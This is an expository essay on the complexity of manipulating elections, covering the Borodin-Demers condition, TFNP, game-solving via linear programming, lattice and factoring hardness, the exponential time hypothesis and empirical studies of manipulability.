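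A statement that is true in an oracle world can be false without the oracle. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a recent example. Bouland and colleagues built an oracle world in which some questions that quantum computers can answer quickly have no interactive proof, a kind of proof in which a checker questions a prover. Without an oracle, all such questions have interactive proofs.

Opinions differ on whether P = NP ∩ coNP. In 2012, Hemaspaandra and colleagues described P ≠ NP ∩ coNP as widely believed. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, calls the equality one of the more plausible conjectures in complexity theory, because problems with short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers tend to turn out easy. For example, testing whether a number is prime was shown to be in P in 2002. In optimization, researchers often show that a solution is the best possible by solving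 a second, "dual" problem that limits how good any solution can be, and when such a dual exists, it usually leads to an efficient algorithm.

Recht's track record comes largely from problems where the same structure gives both the proof of a "no" answer and the algorithm. Factoring is different, because the proof that 91 has no prime factor below 6 relies on the fact that a number has only one prime factorization, which gives no hint about how to find the factors. If P equaled NP ∩ coNP, factoring would be easy and there would be no *one-way permutations*, which are functions that are easy to compute, hard to invert, and never give two inputs the same output. Since only one input produces a given output, that input proves the value of each of its own bits. Questions about those bits are therefore in NP ∩ coNP, and the equality would make them easy to answer.

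### Search problems that always have a solution

The Borodin-Demers condition holds exactly when some problem in TFNP has no polynomial-time algorithm. TFNP is the class of search problems in which every input has at least one solution and solutions are short and quick to check.

One direction starts from a Borodin-Demers set B. The task is to find a satisfying assignment if the input is a formula in B, and to output nothing otherwise. Every input has a solution, and we can check solutions quickly because B is easy to recognize. A polynomial-time algorithm for this task would find a satisfying assignment for every formula in B, which no such algorithm can do.

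The other direction starts with a hard problem in TFNP. The statement "this is a solution for input *x*" can be translated into a formula from which a decoder can recover *x*. The resulting formulas are all satisfiable and easy to recognize, and a method for solving them would also solve the original problem.

This form helps show how the Borodin-Demers condition could hold even if P = NP ∩ coNP. A function that turns every 300-bit string into a 200-bit string must give two different strings the same output, since there are more inputs than outputs. Cryptographic hash functions also shorten their inputs, and much of their use depends on nobody being able to find such a pair. If finding pairs is hard for a suitable family of these functions, the Borodin-Demers condition holds. But there are many pairs, and no single bit is the same in all of them, so it is not clear how to turn this search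 into a hard yes-or-no question in NP ∩ coNP.

In *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness*, Hubáček, Naor and Yogev (2017) make the weaker assumption that some problem in NP is hard on average, meaning that no fast algorithm does well on random inputs. Many inputs to such a problem may have the answer "no", and therefore no solution to find. To get around this, they let the solver choose among several inputs.

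Suppose that a random *n*-bit input has the answer "yes" half the time. Fix 2*n* random *n*-bit strings, called masks. Each mask turns an input *x* into a new input by flipping the bits of *x* wherever the mask has a 1. The task is to find a proof of "yes" for any one of the 2*n* new inputs. For a given *x*, the chance that all of them have the answer "no" is 1 in 2^(2*n*). There are only 2^*n* possible values of *x*, so the chance that any of them has no solution is at most 1 in 2^*n*. Almost any choice of masks therefore gives a search problem that always has a solution. A fast method for solving it would reveal the answers to a noticeable share of random inputs of the original problem, which average-case hardness rules out.

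An algorithm still needs a list of masks that works for every *x*, and a list picked at random may not. Under a further assumption that lets algorithms replace random choices with computed ones, Hubáček, Naor and Yogev obtain an ordinary TFNP problem that is hard on average. The Borodin-Demers condition then follows without relying on the hardness of factoring, lattice problems or any other particular problem.

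### Games leave the list of hard problems

In 2012 factoring was one of several natural problems in NP ∩ coNP without a known polynomial-time algorithm. The others included several games played on graphs, which are now known to be in P.

In a *mean payoff game*, two players, the Maximiser and the Minimiser, move a token along the arrows of a graph forever. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow. Each arrow is labelled with a whole number, the amount the Minimiser pays the Maximiser when the token follows it. The question is whether the Maximiser can keep the long-run average payment at zero or above. Each player has a best strategy that always makes the same choice at the same position. A strategy of this kind is a short proof of "yes" if it guarantees the Maximiser that average, and a short proof of "no" if it lets the Minimiser keep the average below zero.

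In a *parity game*, the positions have numbers instead, and the Maximiser wins if the highest number that comes up infinitely often is even. Software that checks whether other programs behave correctly often has to solve such games. Parity games translate into mean payoff games with very large payments.

Schewe, in *From Parity and Payoff Games to Linear Programming*, published in 2009 a way to turn these games into linear programs. A linear program asks for the largest value of a sum, such as *a* + *b*, when the variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Here is a game with two positions:

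- at A, the Maximiser can stay for a payment of −1 or move to B for a payment of 3
- at B, the Minimiser can stay for a payment of 1 or move to A for a payment of −2

The Maximiser should move to B and the Minimiser should move back, for an average of (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. In the linear program, the payments become powers of a large base, for which 10 is enough here. The variables *a* and *b* stand for the two positions and lie between 0 and 1. We maximize *a* + *b* subject to:

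- *a* ≤ 10^−1 · *a* + 10^3 · *b*
- *b* ≤ 10^1 · *b*
- *b* ≤ 10^−2 · *a*

The Minimiser's position has one inequality for each arrow, because the Maximiser must be able to respond to whichever arrow the Minimiser chooses. The Maximiser needs only one good arrow, so the Maximiser's position has a single inequality with a sum. The best solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.01. Both values are above zero, so the Maximiser can keep the average at zero or above from either position.

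If the move from A to B is worth 1 instead of 3, the average of the same cycle drops to −0.5. The first inequality becomes *a* ≤ 0.1 · *a* + 10 · *b*. Since *b* is at most 0.01 · *a*, the right side is at most 0.2 · *a*, so *a* and *b* must be 0 and the Maximiser can't succeed from anywhere.

The first inequality should use the larger of the two terms, but that can't be written in a linear program. Schewe instead uses the sum, which is at most twice the larger term. In base 10, a factor of two is an error of about 0.3 in a payment. A cycle in this game has at most two positions, so the errors add up to less than 1 and can't make a negative whole-number total look like zero.

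The trick produces very large numbers. A payment of one million takes seven digits to write, but it becomes the coefficient 10^1,000,000, which takes more than a million digits. The older polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming are only *weakly* polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that their number of arithmetic operations can grow with the number of digits in the input, so they can take exponential time on Schewe's programs.

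On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a *strongly* polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of operations does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Schewe's reduction alone does not turn this into a fast algorithm for the games, because an ordinary computer takes a long time to do even one operation on numbers with millions of digits. In 2009 Schewe thought this obstacle could probably be avoided, but did not prove it. According to Recht, OpenAI's paper does put the remaining game problems in P.

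Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, separately lists the result about games, a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, some moves are left to chance and both players see everything. Mean payoff games are stochastic games without the chance moves, so the result also covers mean payoff and parity games.

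A puzzle formula built from such a game is therefore no longer hard to solve. Its solution consists of a winning strategy for one player and a record of the check, and an algorithm can now compute both in polynomial time. Recht knows of only three problems in NP ∩ coNP that still have no known efficient algorithm: factoring, discrete logarithms and *unknotting*, which asks whether a tangled loop of string can become a plain circle without being cut.

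### Lattice problems

Recht's list omits lattice problems, which also support the Borodin-Demers condition. A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of given vectors. For example, the vectors (4, 1) and (11, 4) generate a lattice. A nineteenth-century theorem of Hermann Minkowski guarantees that this lattice contains a nonzero vector of length at most √10, or about 3.2. Both given vectors are longer than that, but subtracting three times the first from the second gives (−1, 1), whose length is about 1.4.

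Minkowski's theorem gives a similar guarantee in any number of dimensions, so finding a vector within Minkowski's bound is a problem in TFNP. The problem is easy in two dimensions, but no known algorithm for ordinary computers solves it in time polynomial in the number of dimensions. A fast method would break the lattice-based encryption that standards bodies have chosen to withstand quantum computers.

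In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on some of the mathematics behind that encryption. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes it as a *quasi-polynomial*-time quantum algorithm for two structured lattice problems, RingLWE and ModuleLWE. The exponent in a quasi-polynomial running time grows slowly with input size instead of staying fixed. Aaronson considers the algorithm impractical even with a large quantum computer. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that it only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards.

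The Borodin-Demers condition concerns polynomial time on ordinary computers, so this attack does not affect it. Factoring and discrete logarithms have been in a similar position for 32 years. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, recalls that Peter Shor found efficient quantum algorithms for both, but says that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 on a quantum computer. If attackers had large quantum computers, though, they could find a winning vote hidden by either problem.

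### What the public knows about factoring

The fastest published method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer is the number field sieve. For a number N, it takes roughly

e^(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps, which is less than exponential in the number of digits but more than polynomial. In November 2026 Google published papers on the method, which some people took for a new way to break codes. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), Charles Guillemet of the company Ledger pointed out that they only prove this running time without unproven assumptions and contain no faster algorithm. An Anthropic engineer had used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number in September. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes that success to well-coordinated computing power,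 not to a new algorithm.

The rumors grew after Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain" that OpenAI and Anthropic had results relevant to code-breaking. Others turned this into a claim that an AI company could factor large numbers in polynomial time. Two days later, Aaronson rejected the rumor of a practical method, as EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported. On 28 November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found that no company had published a factoring algorithm or shown that it could break a key of realistic size for RSA, a widely used form of encryption that depends on the difficulty of factoring.

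The rumors did have some basis, though. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and do not name the affected systems. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers.

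Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discovery. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him telling people to assume that it concerns anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a version of the discrete logarithm problem. An example of this problem in its simplest form is to find which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. The answer is the third, because 27 = 3 × 7 + 6. If Prince's advice describes the discovery accurately, the discovery affects two of the three problems on the list that Recht had published five days before the joint statement.

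A new factoring algorithm could threaten cryptography without running in polynomial time. For a 2,048-bit number, a common size for RSA keys, the formula for the number field sieve gives about 10^35 steps. A method with the same formula but exponents of 1/4 and 3/4 instead of 1/3 and 2/3 would need fewer than 10^23 steps, which could put such keys within reach of a wealthy attacker. Its running time would still grow faster than any polynomial, so the argument from factoring to P ≠ NP ∩ coNP would be unaffected.

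The public evidence therefore doesn't settle whether factoring is hard in the sense that the election results need. Its long record of resisting attack is weaker support than it was in 2012, because the most recent attacks are secret. If a polynomial-time algorithm appears, puzzle formulas built from factoring questions will become as easy as those built from games. Support for the Borodin-Demers condition would then have to come from other problems, such as those involving lattices and hash functions.

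### P versus NP and the exponential time hypothesis

P ≠ NP, the weakest statement in the chain, remains unproved. After OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, Fortnow wrote that none of them brought the question closer to an answer. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, published that November, Fortnow (2026) still listed P versus NP among the problems AI had not solved, and expected a solution to need new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

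Later in October OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the *exponential time hypothesis*. This was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three literals per clause, needs time 2^(*cn*) on formulas with *n* variables, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the new algorithm handles clauses of any fixed length. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is 2 to a power proportional to

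*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The algorithm also works on puzzle formulas. We can rewrite the combined formula "(z and Yes(*q*)) or (not z and No(*q*))" as short clauses joined by "and" by adding "not z" to every clause of Yes(*q*) and "z" to every clause of No(*q*). If z = 1, the clauses from No(*q*) are automatically true and those from Yes(*q*) must still hold. If z = 0, it is the other way round. Each clause becomes one literal longer, and the number of variables stays the same.

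So a voter under E1 can now find the winning ballot in less than fully exponential time. The hardness results for elections still hold, because they rule out only *polynomial-time* algorithms that always succeed, and the new bound is far from polynomial. For formulas of moderate size, the bound is no improvement on exhaustive search. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant factor in the exponent, the bound for a formula with 1,000 variables is about 2^1,050, which is worse than trying all 2^1,000 assignments. It is better than exhaustive search only above 65,536 variables.

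## Are the hard cases rare, and do artificial voting systems matter?

The search problems under E1 to E6 are hard in the sense that every polynomial-time algorithm fails on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs could still be so rare that no attacker ever encounters one. Critics can also object that nobody would hold an election under a system like E1 or E3, whatever its theoretical value.

### Counting the hard elections

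In 2012 Hemaspaandra and colleagues addressed the worry about rarity with a theorem on how hardness carries over from NP ∩ coNP to elections. Let *f* be a function that never decreases. Suppose that for some yes-or-no problem in NP ∩ coNP, every polynomial-time algorithm gives the wrong answer on at least *f*(*n*) of the inputs up to length *n*. Then each of the twelve attack types with a possible gap has an election system with these properties:

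- the winner problem and the decision problem are easy
- for some fixed ε greater than zero, every polynomial-time search algorithm fails on at least *f*(*n*^ε) of the inputs up to length *n*

The proof translates each hard question into a formula and then into an election. Both translations are one-to-one, so the number of hard cases doesn't fall. But the elections take much more space to write down than the original questions, and the exponent ε accounts for this increase in input length.

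The loss can be severe. Suppose that *f*(*n*) = 2^√*n* and that the translation cubes the length. Every algorithm then fails on at least 2^10 = 1,024 of the questions up to length 100. These questions become elections of length up to 1,000,000, so the guarantee is 1,024 hard inputs out of about 10^301,030 strings of zeros and ones up to that length.

Starting from a harder problem doesn't help much. There is no yes-or-no problem on which every algorithm fails for much more than half of the inputs, since either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time. Even if every algorithm failed on half of the starting problem's inputs, the guaranteed number of hard inputs at length 1,000,000 would rise to only about 10^30, which is still a negligible share.

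The theorem gives only a minimum, and the true number may be much larger. For example, under E1 each formula yields a different hard election for each choice of favorite, but the proof needs only one of them.

The theorem has two versions, which differ in how often the bound has to hold. In the weaker one, each algorithm has to reach the required number of errors only at *infinitely many lengths*. With *f*(*n*) = 2^√*n*, those lengths might be 100, 10,000, 100,000,000 and so on, each the square of the one before. An algorithm with 1,024 errors up to length 100 might make no more until just before length 10,000, where *f* requires about 10^30. An attacker whose elections all had lengths within these gaps might never see a failure.

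The stronger version both assumes and concludes that the bound holds at *almost every length*, meaning all but finitely many. This rules out such stretches from some point on, but it doesn't identify that point, so the exceptions could include every length up to a billion.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues point out that the same loss occurs with NP-complete problems. They find it natural to conjecture that, for some problems in NP, every fast method fails about half the time. Even if that is true, a familiar NP-complete problem would inherit only about 2^(*n*^ε) hard inputs, which fits the common experience that such problems are often easy in practice.

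Hemaspaandra calls these results "quite powerful evidence" that the hardness of search is not a trick confined to extremely infrequent cases. Given the numbers above, that seems too strong if "infrequent" refers to a share of all inputs. I think a better argument would start from how someone might deliberately make a hard election.

Instead of picking a random string, a designer can multiply two large random primes, write a question about the product's factors as a formula, and use that formula to name the candidates. Finding the winning vote then reveals the factors. A search algorithm that succeeded in one percent of elections made this way would also factor one percent of the products. So if such products are hard to factor on average, finding the winning vote is hard on average too.

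### How often familiar rules can be manipulated

Researchers have asked how often a voter could gain by voting insincerely under familiar rules if everyone's ballots were random. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) credit Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan with the first general answer, which covers three candidates. *The Geometry of Manipulation*, their 2009 paper, extends it to four or more.

Their theorem covers *neutral* rules that always elect exactly one candidate. Under a neutral rule, if two candidates trade places on every ballot, they also trade places in the result. A profile is a complete list of ballots, one for each voter. Let δ be the share of profiles on which the rule disagrees with the most similar dictatorship. With *n* voters and *q* candidates, some voter can gain by changing her ballot in at least this share of all profiles:

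δ² / (10^4 · *n*^3 · *q*^30)

For fewer than twenty candidates, the same paper gives a better bound, with 2 · *n*^3 · *q*^6 · (*q*!)^2 as the denominator. For 100 voters, four candidates and δ = 1/2, this bound guarantees about five manipulable profiles in every 100 trillion.

That number is tiny, but the theorem's main point is that the bound shrinks only polynomially as voters and candidates are added. Some decline with the number of voters is unavoidable. Under plurality, for example, a single voter can change the result only if the leaders are tied or one vote apart, which is less likely in a larger electorate.

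The paper also proves a polynomial bound for a blind attempt at manipulation, where a randomly chosen voter randomly shuffles four neighboring candidates on her ballot. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely." But the result is an average over random elections, so a voter who faces a particular set of ballots may have no profitable vote, or one that is very hard to find.

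The assumption of random ballots matters too. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) notes that for any rule one can choose a distribution of votes that contains only profiles where nobody can gain.

### Why these theorems do not rule out E1

E1 is not neutral, so the 2009 theorem doesn't apply to it. Later work, including *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011), removed the neutrality condition. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) presents the general result that, with three or more candidates, the share of manipulable profiles has a polynomial lower bound if the rule is far enough from every rule that can't be manipulated.

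E1 can be extremely close to such a rule. Suppose the puzzle formula has 100 variables and one solution, and a thousand voters cast random ballots. The chance that any of them solves the formula is less than one in 10^26, so practically every election has no winner.

The theorem requires exactly one winner, so E1 can be modified to elect the first candidate by name when it would elect nobody, and the first by name among its winners when it would elect several. The modified rule almost always elects the same candidate, so it is nearly identical to a rule that ignores the ballots. Nobody can manipulate such a rule, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing here.

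Almost every profile can be manipulated under the modified rule, because any voter whose favorite isn't winning could elect that favorite by submitting a ballot that solves the formula. But a randomly chosen ballot has practically no chance of doing so. The number of manipulable elections therefore doesn't measure how hard the manipulations are to find.

### Coalitions and experiments

If the ballots of the other *n* voters are uniformly random, the critical size for a coalition is around √*n*. With 10,000 other voters, a coalition much smaller than 100 can rarely change the result, and one much larger than 100 nearly always can. Xia and Conitzer proved a result of this kind for *generalized scoring rules*. According to *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012), these include plurality, Borda, veto, approval, Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and the single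 transferable vote.

*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) shows that a coalition's chance of success rises smoothly around the critical size for all these rules. Many hard computational problems instead have a sharp jump, with the hardest cases near it. The smooth rise therefore suggests that deciding whether a coalition can succeed may be easy in practice.

That evidence is about the decision problem. If a coalition is much larger than √*n*, "yes" is nearly always the right answer, and one can give it without finding any of the ballots the coalition should cast. Experiments that run a search algorithm are more relevant to an attacker.

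Walsh did this for veto with three candidates and weighted votes in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009). Lin (2011), in *Solving Election Manipulation Using Integer Partitioning Problems*, describes the experiments and gives an example of the underlying problem. Voters with weights 10 and 6 have vetoed Cleo, one with weight 8 has vetoed Ann, and two with weights 4 and 2 have vetoed Ben. The candidate with the least total weight of vetoes wins:

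| | Cleo | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes so far | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| Vetoes still needed for Cleo to win | – | 8 | 10 |

Four strategic voters with weights 6, 5, 4 and 3 want Cleo to win. Their weights add up to 18, exactly enough. The voters with weights 5 and 3 must veto Ann, and the other two must veto Ben. All three candidates then tie at 16. In general, the coalition has to divide a list of numbers between two rivals, which is closely related to the NP-complete problem of splitting a list into two parts with equal sums.

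Walsh used an algorithm that explores possible divisions as the branches of a tree. For most types of uncorrelated votes, it needed only slightly more than one branch on average to find a manipulation or prove that none existed.

Hard cases appeared when all the other voters vetoed Cleo and the coalition had exactly twice their total weight. The coalition then has to split its weights into two equal halves, and the running time grew exponentially with the coalition's size. But adding one voter with a random veto could make the problem easy again. If that voter vetoes Ann or Ben, the coalition no longer needs an exact split, and if the voter vetoes Cleo, the coalition doesn't have enough weight.

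After some changes to the algorithms, Lin confirmed that veto is also easy to manipulate with more than three candidates. The same methods did not work well for other scoring rules with four or more candidates. Lin left open whether those rules are harder to manipulate or the algorithms are too weak.

Walsh also tested the single transferable vote in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), and the results added to doubts that computational complexity protects elections in practice.

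Elections may have other protections against manipulation. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026), which concerns the single-winner form of this rule, cites recent work by Durand showing that few profiles are manipulable in most settings. It also cites evidence that people find this kind of manipulation mentally demanding, which encourages them to vote sincerely.

A person or program can fail to find a profitable vote even when the computation is trivial. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) tests whether AI language models can find such votes under plurality, Borda, approval, instant-runoff and Copeland. Each election has five voters and three to five candidates, and the model knows the other four ballots. With so few candidates, a simple program can try every ballot. Half of the benchmark's 600 elections are manipulable by design, so it tests search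 and does not estimate how often opportunities to manipulate arise.

All these experiments concern familiar rules, so they aren't evidence that the puzzle formulas under E1 are easy to solve. But they do suggest that an NP-completeness proof shouldn't be relied on to protect a real election.

### Would anyone adopt these systems?

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by whether it has certain basic properties. Three of the simplest are:

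| Property | Meaning | E1 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | exchanging two voters' ballots doesn't change the result | yes | yes |
| Neutrality | the rule treats all candidates alike | no | no |
| Unanimity | a candidate whom every voter ranks first wins | no | no |

Hemaspaandra and colleagues made all their constructed systems anonymous, so the other two properties are the problem.

The eight-candidate example shows that E1 isn't neutral. A single voter can elect Cleo with the ballot Cleo > Ann > Ben > Dora > Gus > Fay > Ed > Hal. If Gus and Fay trade places, a neutral rule must still elect Cleo, because only two losing candidates have moved. Under E1, the new ballot doesn't solve the formula, so nobody wins.

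E3 fails in a different way. In the four-candidate example, the names encode the formula "x and not y". If one of two voters ranks Ben first and the other ranks Cleo first, their first choices encode the solution and Ann wins. If Ann and Dora then trade places on both ballots, a neutral rule must elect Dora. E3 still elects Ann because it depends only on first choices, which haven't changed.

Both E1 and E3 can violate unanimity. In the E1 example, suppose a hundred voters all submit Cleo > Ann > Ben > Dora > Fay > Gus > Ed > Hal. This ballot doesn't solve the formula, so nobody wins, although everyone ranked Cleo first. Under E3, if there are only two voters and both rank Cleo first, the rule elects Ann because their first choices coincide.

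The gap for constructive manipulation doesn't depend on E1 violating unanimity. We can change E1 so that a candidate ranked first by every voter is the only winner, and leave it the same in all other cases. Counting the winners is still easy.

The decision problem also stays easy. If there are no strategic voters, we just count the votes. Suppose there is at least one. If all the other voters rank the favorite first, or there are no other voters, the strategic voters can succeed by ranking the favorite first. If some other voter ranks a different candidate first, the new rule can't make the favorite win, so the strategic voters succeed exactly when the formula is in B.

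The search is still hard, for example, when one ordinary voter ranks Ann first and one strategic voter wants Cleo to win. The two voters can't be unanimous for Cleo, so the strategic voter has to solve the formula.

Neutrality is a more serious obstacle because E1 stores its formula in the candidates' names, which a neutral rule can't use to decide who wins.

### What an artificial system can prove

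Hemaspaandra concedes that the election systems are "likely not very natural", since they are built from hypothetical hard sets in NP ∩ coNP. But the attacks on them are the standard ones that researchers had studied for years.

If a Borodin-Demers set exists, these systems refute the general claim that an attack is easy to find whenever it is easy to tell whether one exists. The claim is then false for manipulation, bribery and several types of partition, whether or not anyone would adopt the systems.

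A critic can respond by narrowing the claim to neutral rules, or to rules that organizations use. E1 to E6 are not evidence against the narrower claim. A literature search found no natural or neutral rule for which finding an attack is harder than deciding whether one exists.

One defense of named candidates is that control problems require them. Carleton and colleagues point out that one can't assume the candidates are always numbered consecutively from 1. If the chair deletes candidate 2 from an election with candidates 1, 2 and 3, candidates 1 and 3 remain. Partition also produces smaller elections with some numbers missing.

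This explains why the candidates need names, but not why a rule should let those names affect the result. Plurality also uses names to identify which candidate each vote is for, and it is neutral.

Carleton and colleagues also note that allowing rules to use candidates' names makes their results stronger. For example, their proof that certain pairs of attacks have equally hard searches covers every election system, including all the neutral ones. The result that search always reduces to decision for fourteen attack types is stronger for the same reason. For the twelve types with a possible gap, however, allowing names makes a counterexample easier to build, so the result is weaker than one for a neutral rule would be.

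### Vulnerable and certifiably vulnerable

*Anyone but Him* already distinguished *vulnerable* systems, where control is easy to detect, from *certifiably vulnerable* ones, where the chair's best action is also easy to find. In the 2007 journal version, Hemaspaandra and colleagues define the best action as the successful one that adds or deletes the fewest voters or candidates. For control by partition, any successful partition counts as best.

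Later papers mostly relaxed the requirement from finding the best action to finding any successful one. Under this weaker requirement, certifiable vulnerability means that the search problem is easy.

For plurality, approval and the Condorcet rule, the 2007 paper lists 21 combinations of rule and attack as vulnerable, and all 21 are certifiably vulnerable. If a Borodin-Demers set exists, however, E3 is vulnerable to partition of voters but not certifiably vulnerable.

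A gap between search and decision is unlikely under familiar voting rules. Hemaspaandra and colleagues observe that published algorithms usually construct the attack itself. The gap also cannot occur when the decision problem is NP-complete.

To find a gap under a familiar rule, one would therefore have to look at manipulation, bribery or one of the partition attacks in the group of twelve, in a case where nobody has yet found either an algorithm that constructs the attack or a proof that the decision problem is NP-complete. Showing the gap would also require a fast way to tell that an attack exists and a reason to believe that no fast method can always produce it. The constructions with puzzle formulas provide both by design, but they don't show how to find such a case among rules that people already use.
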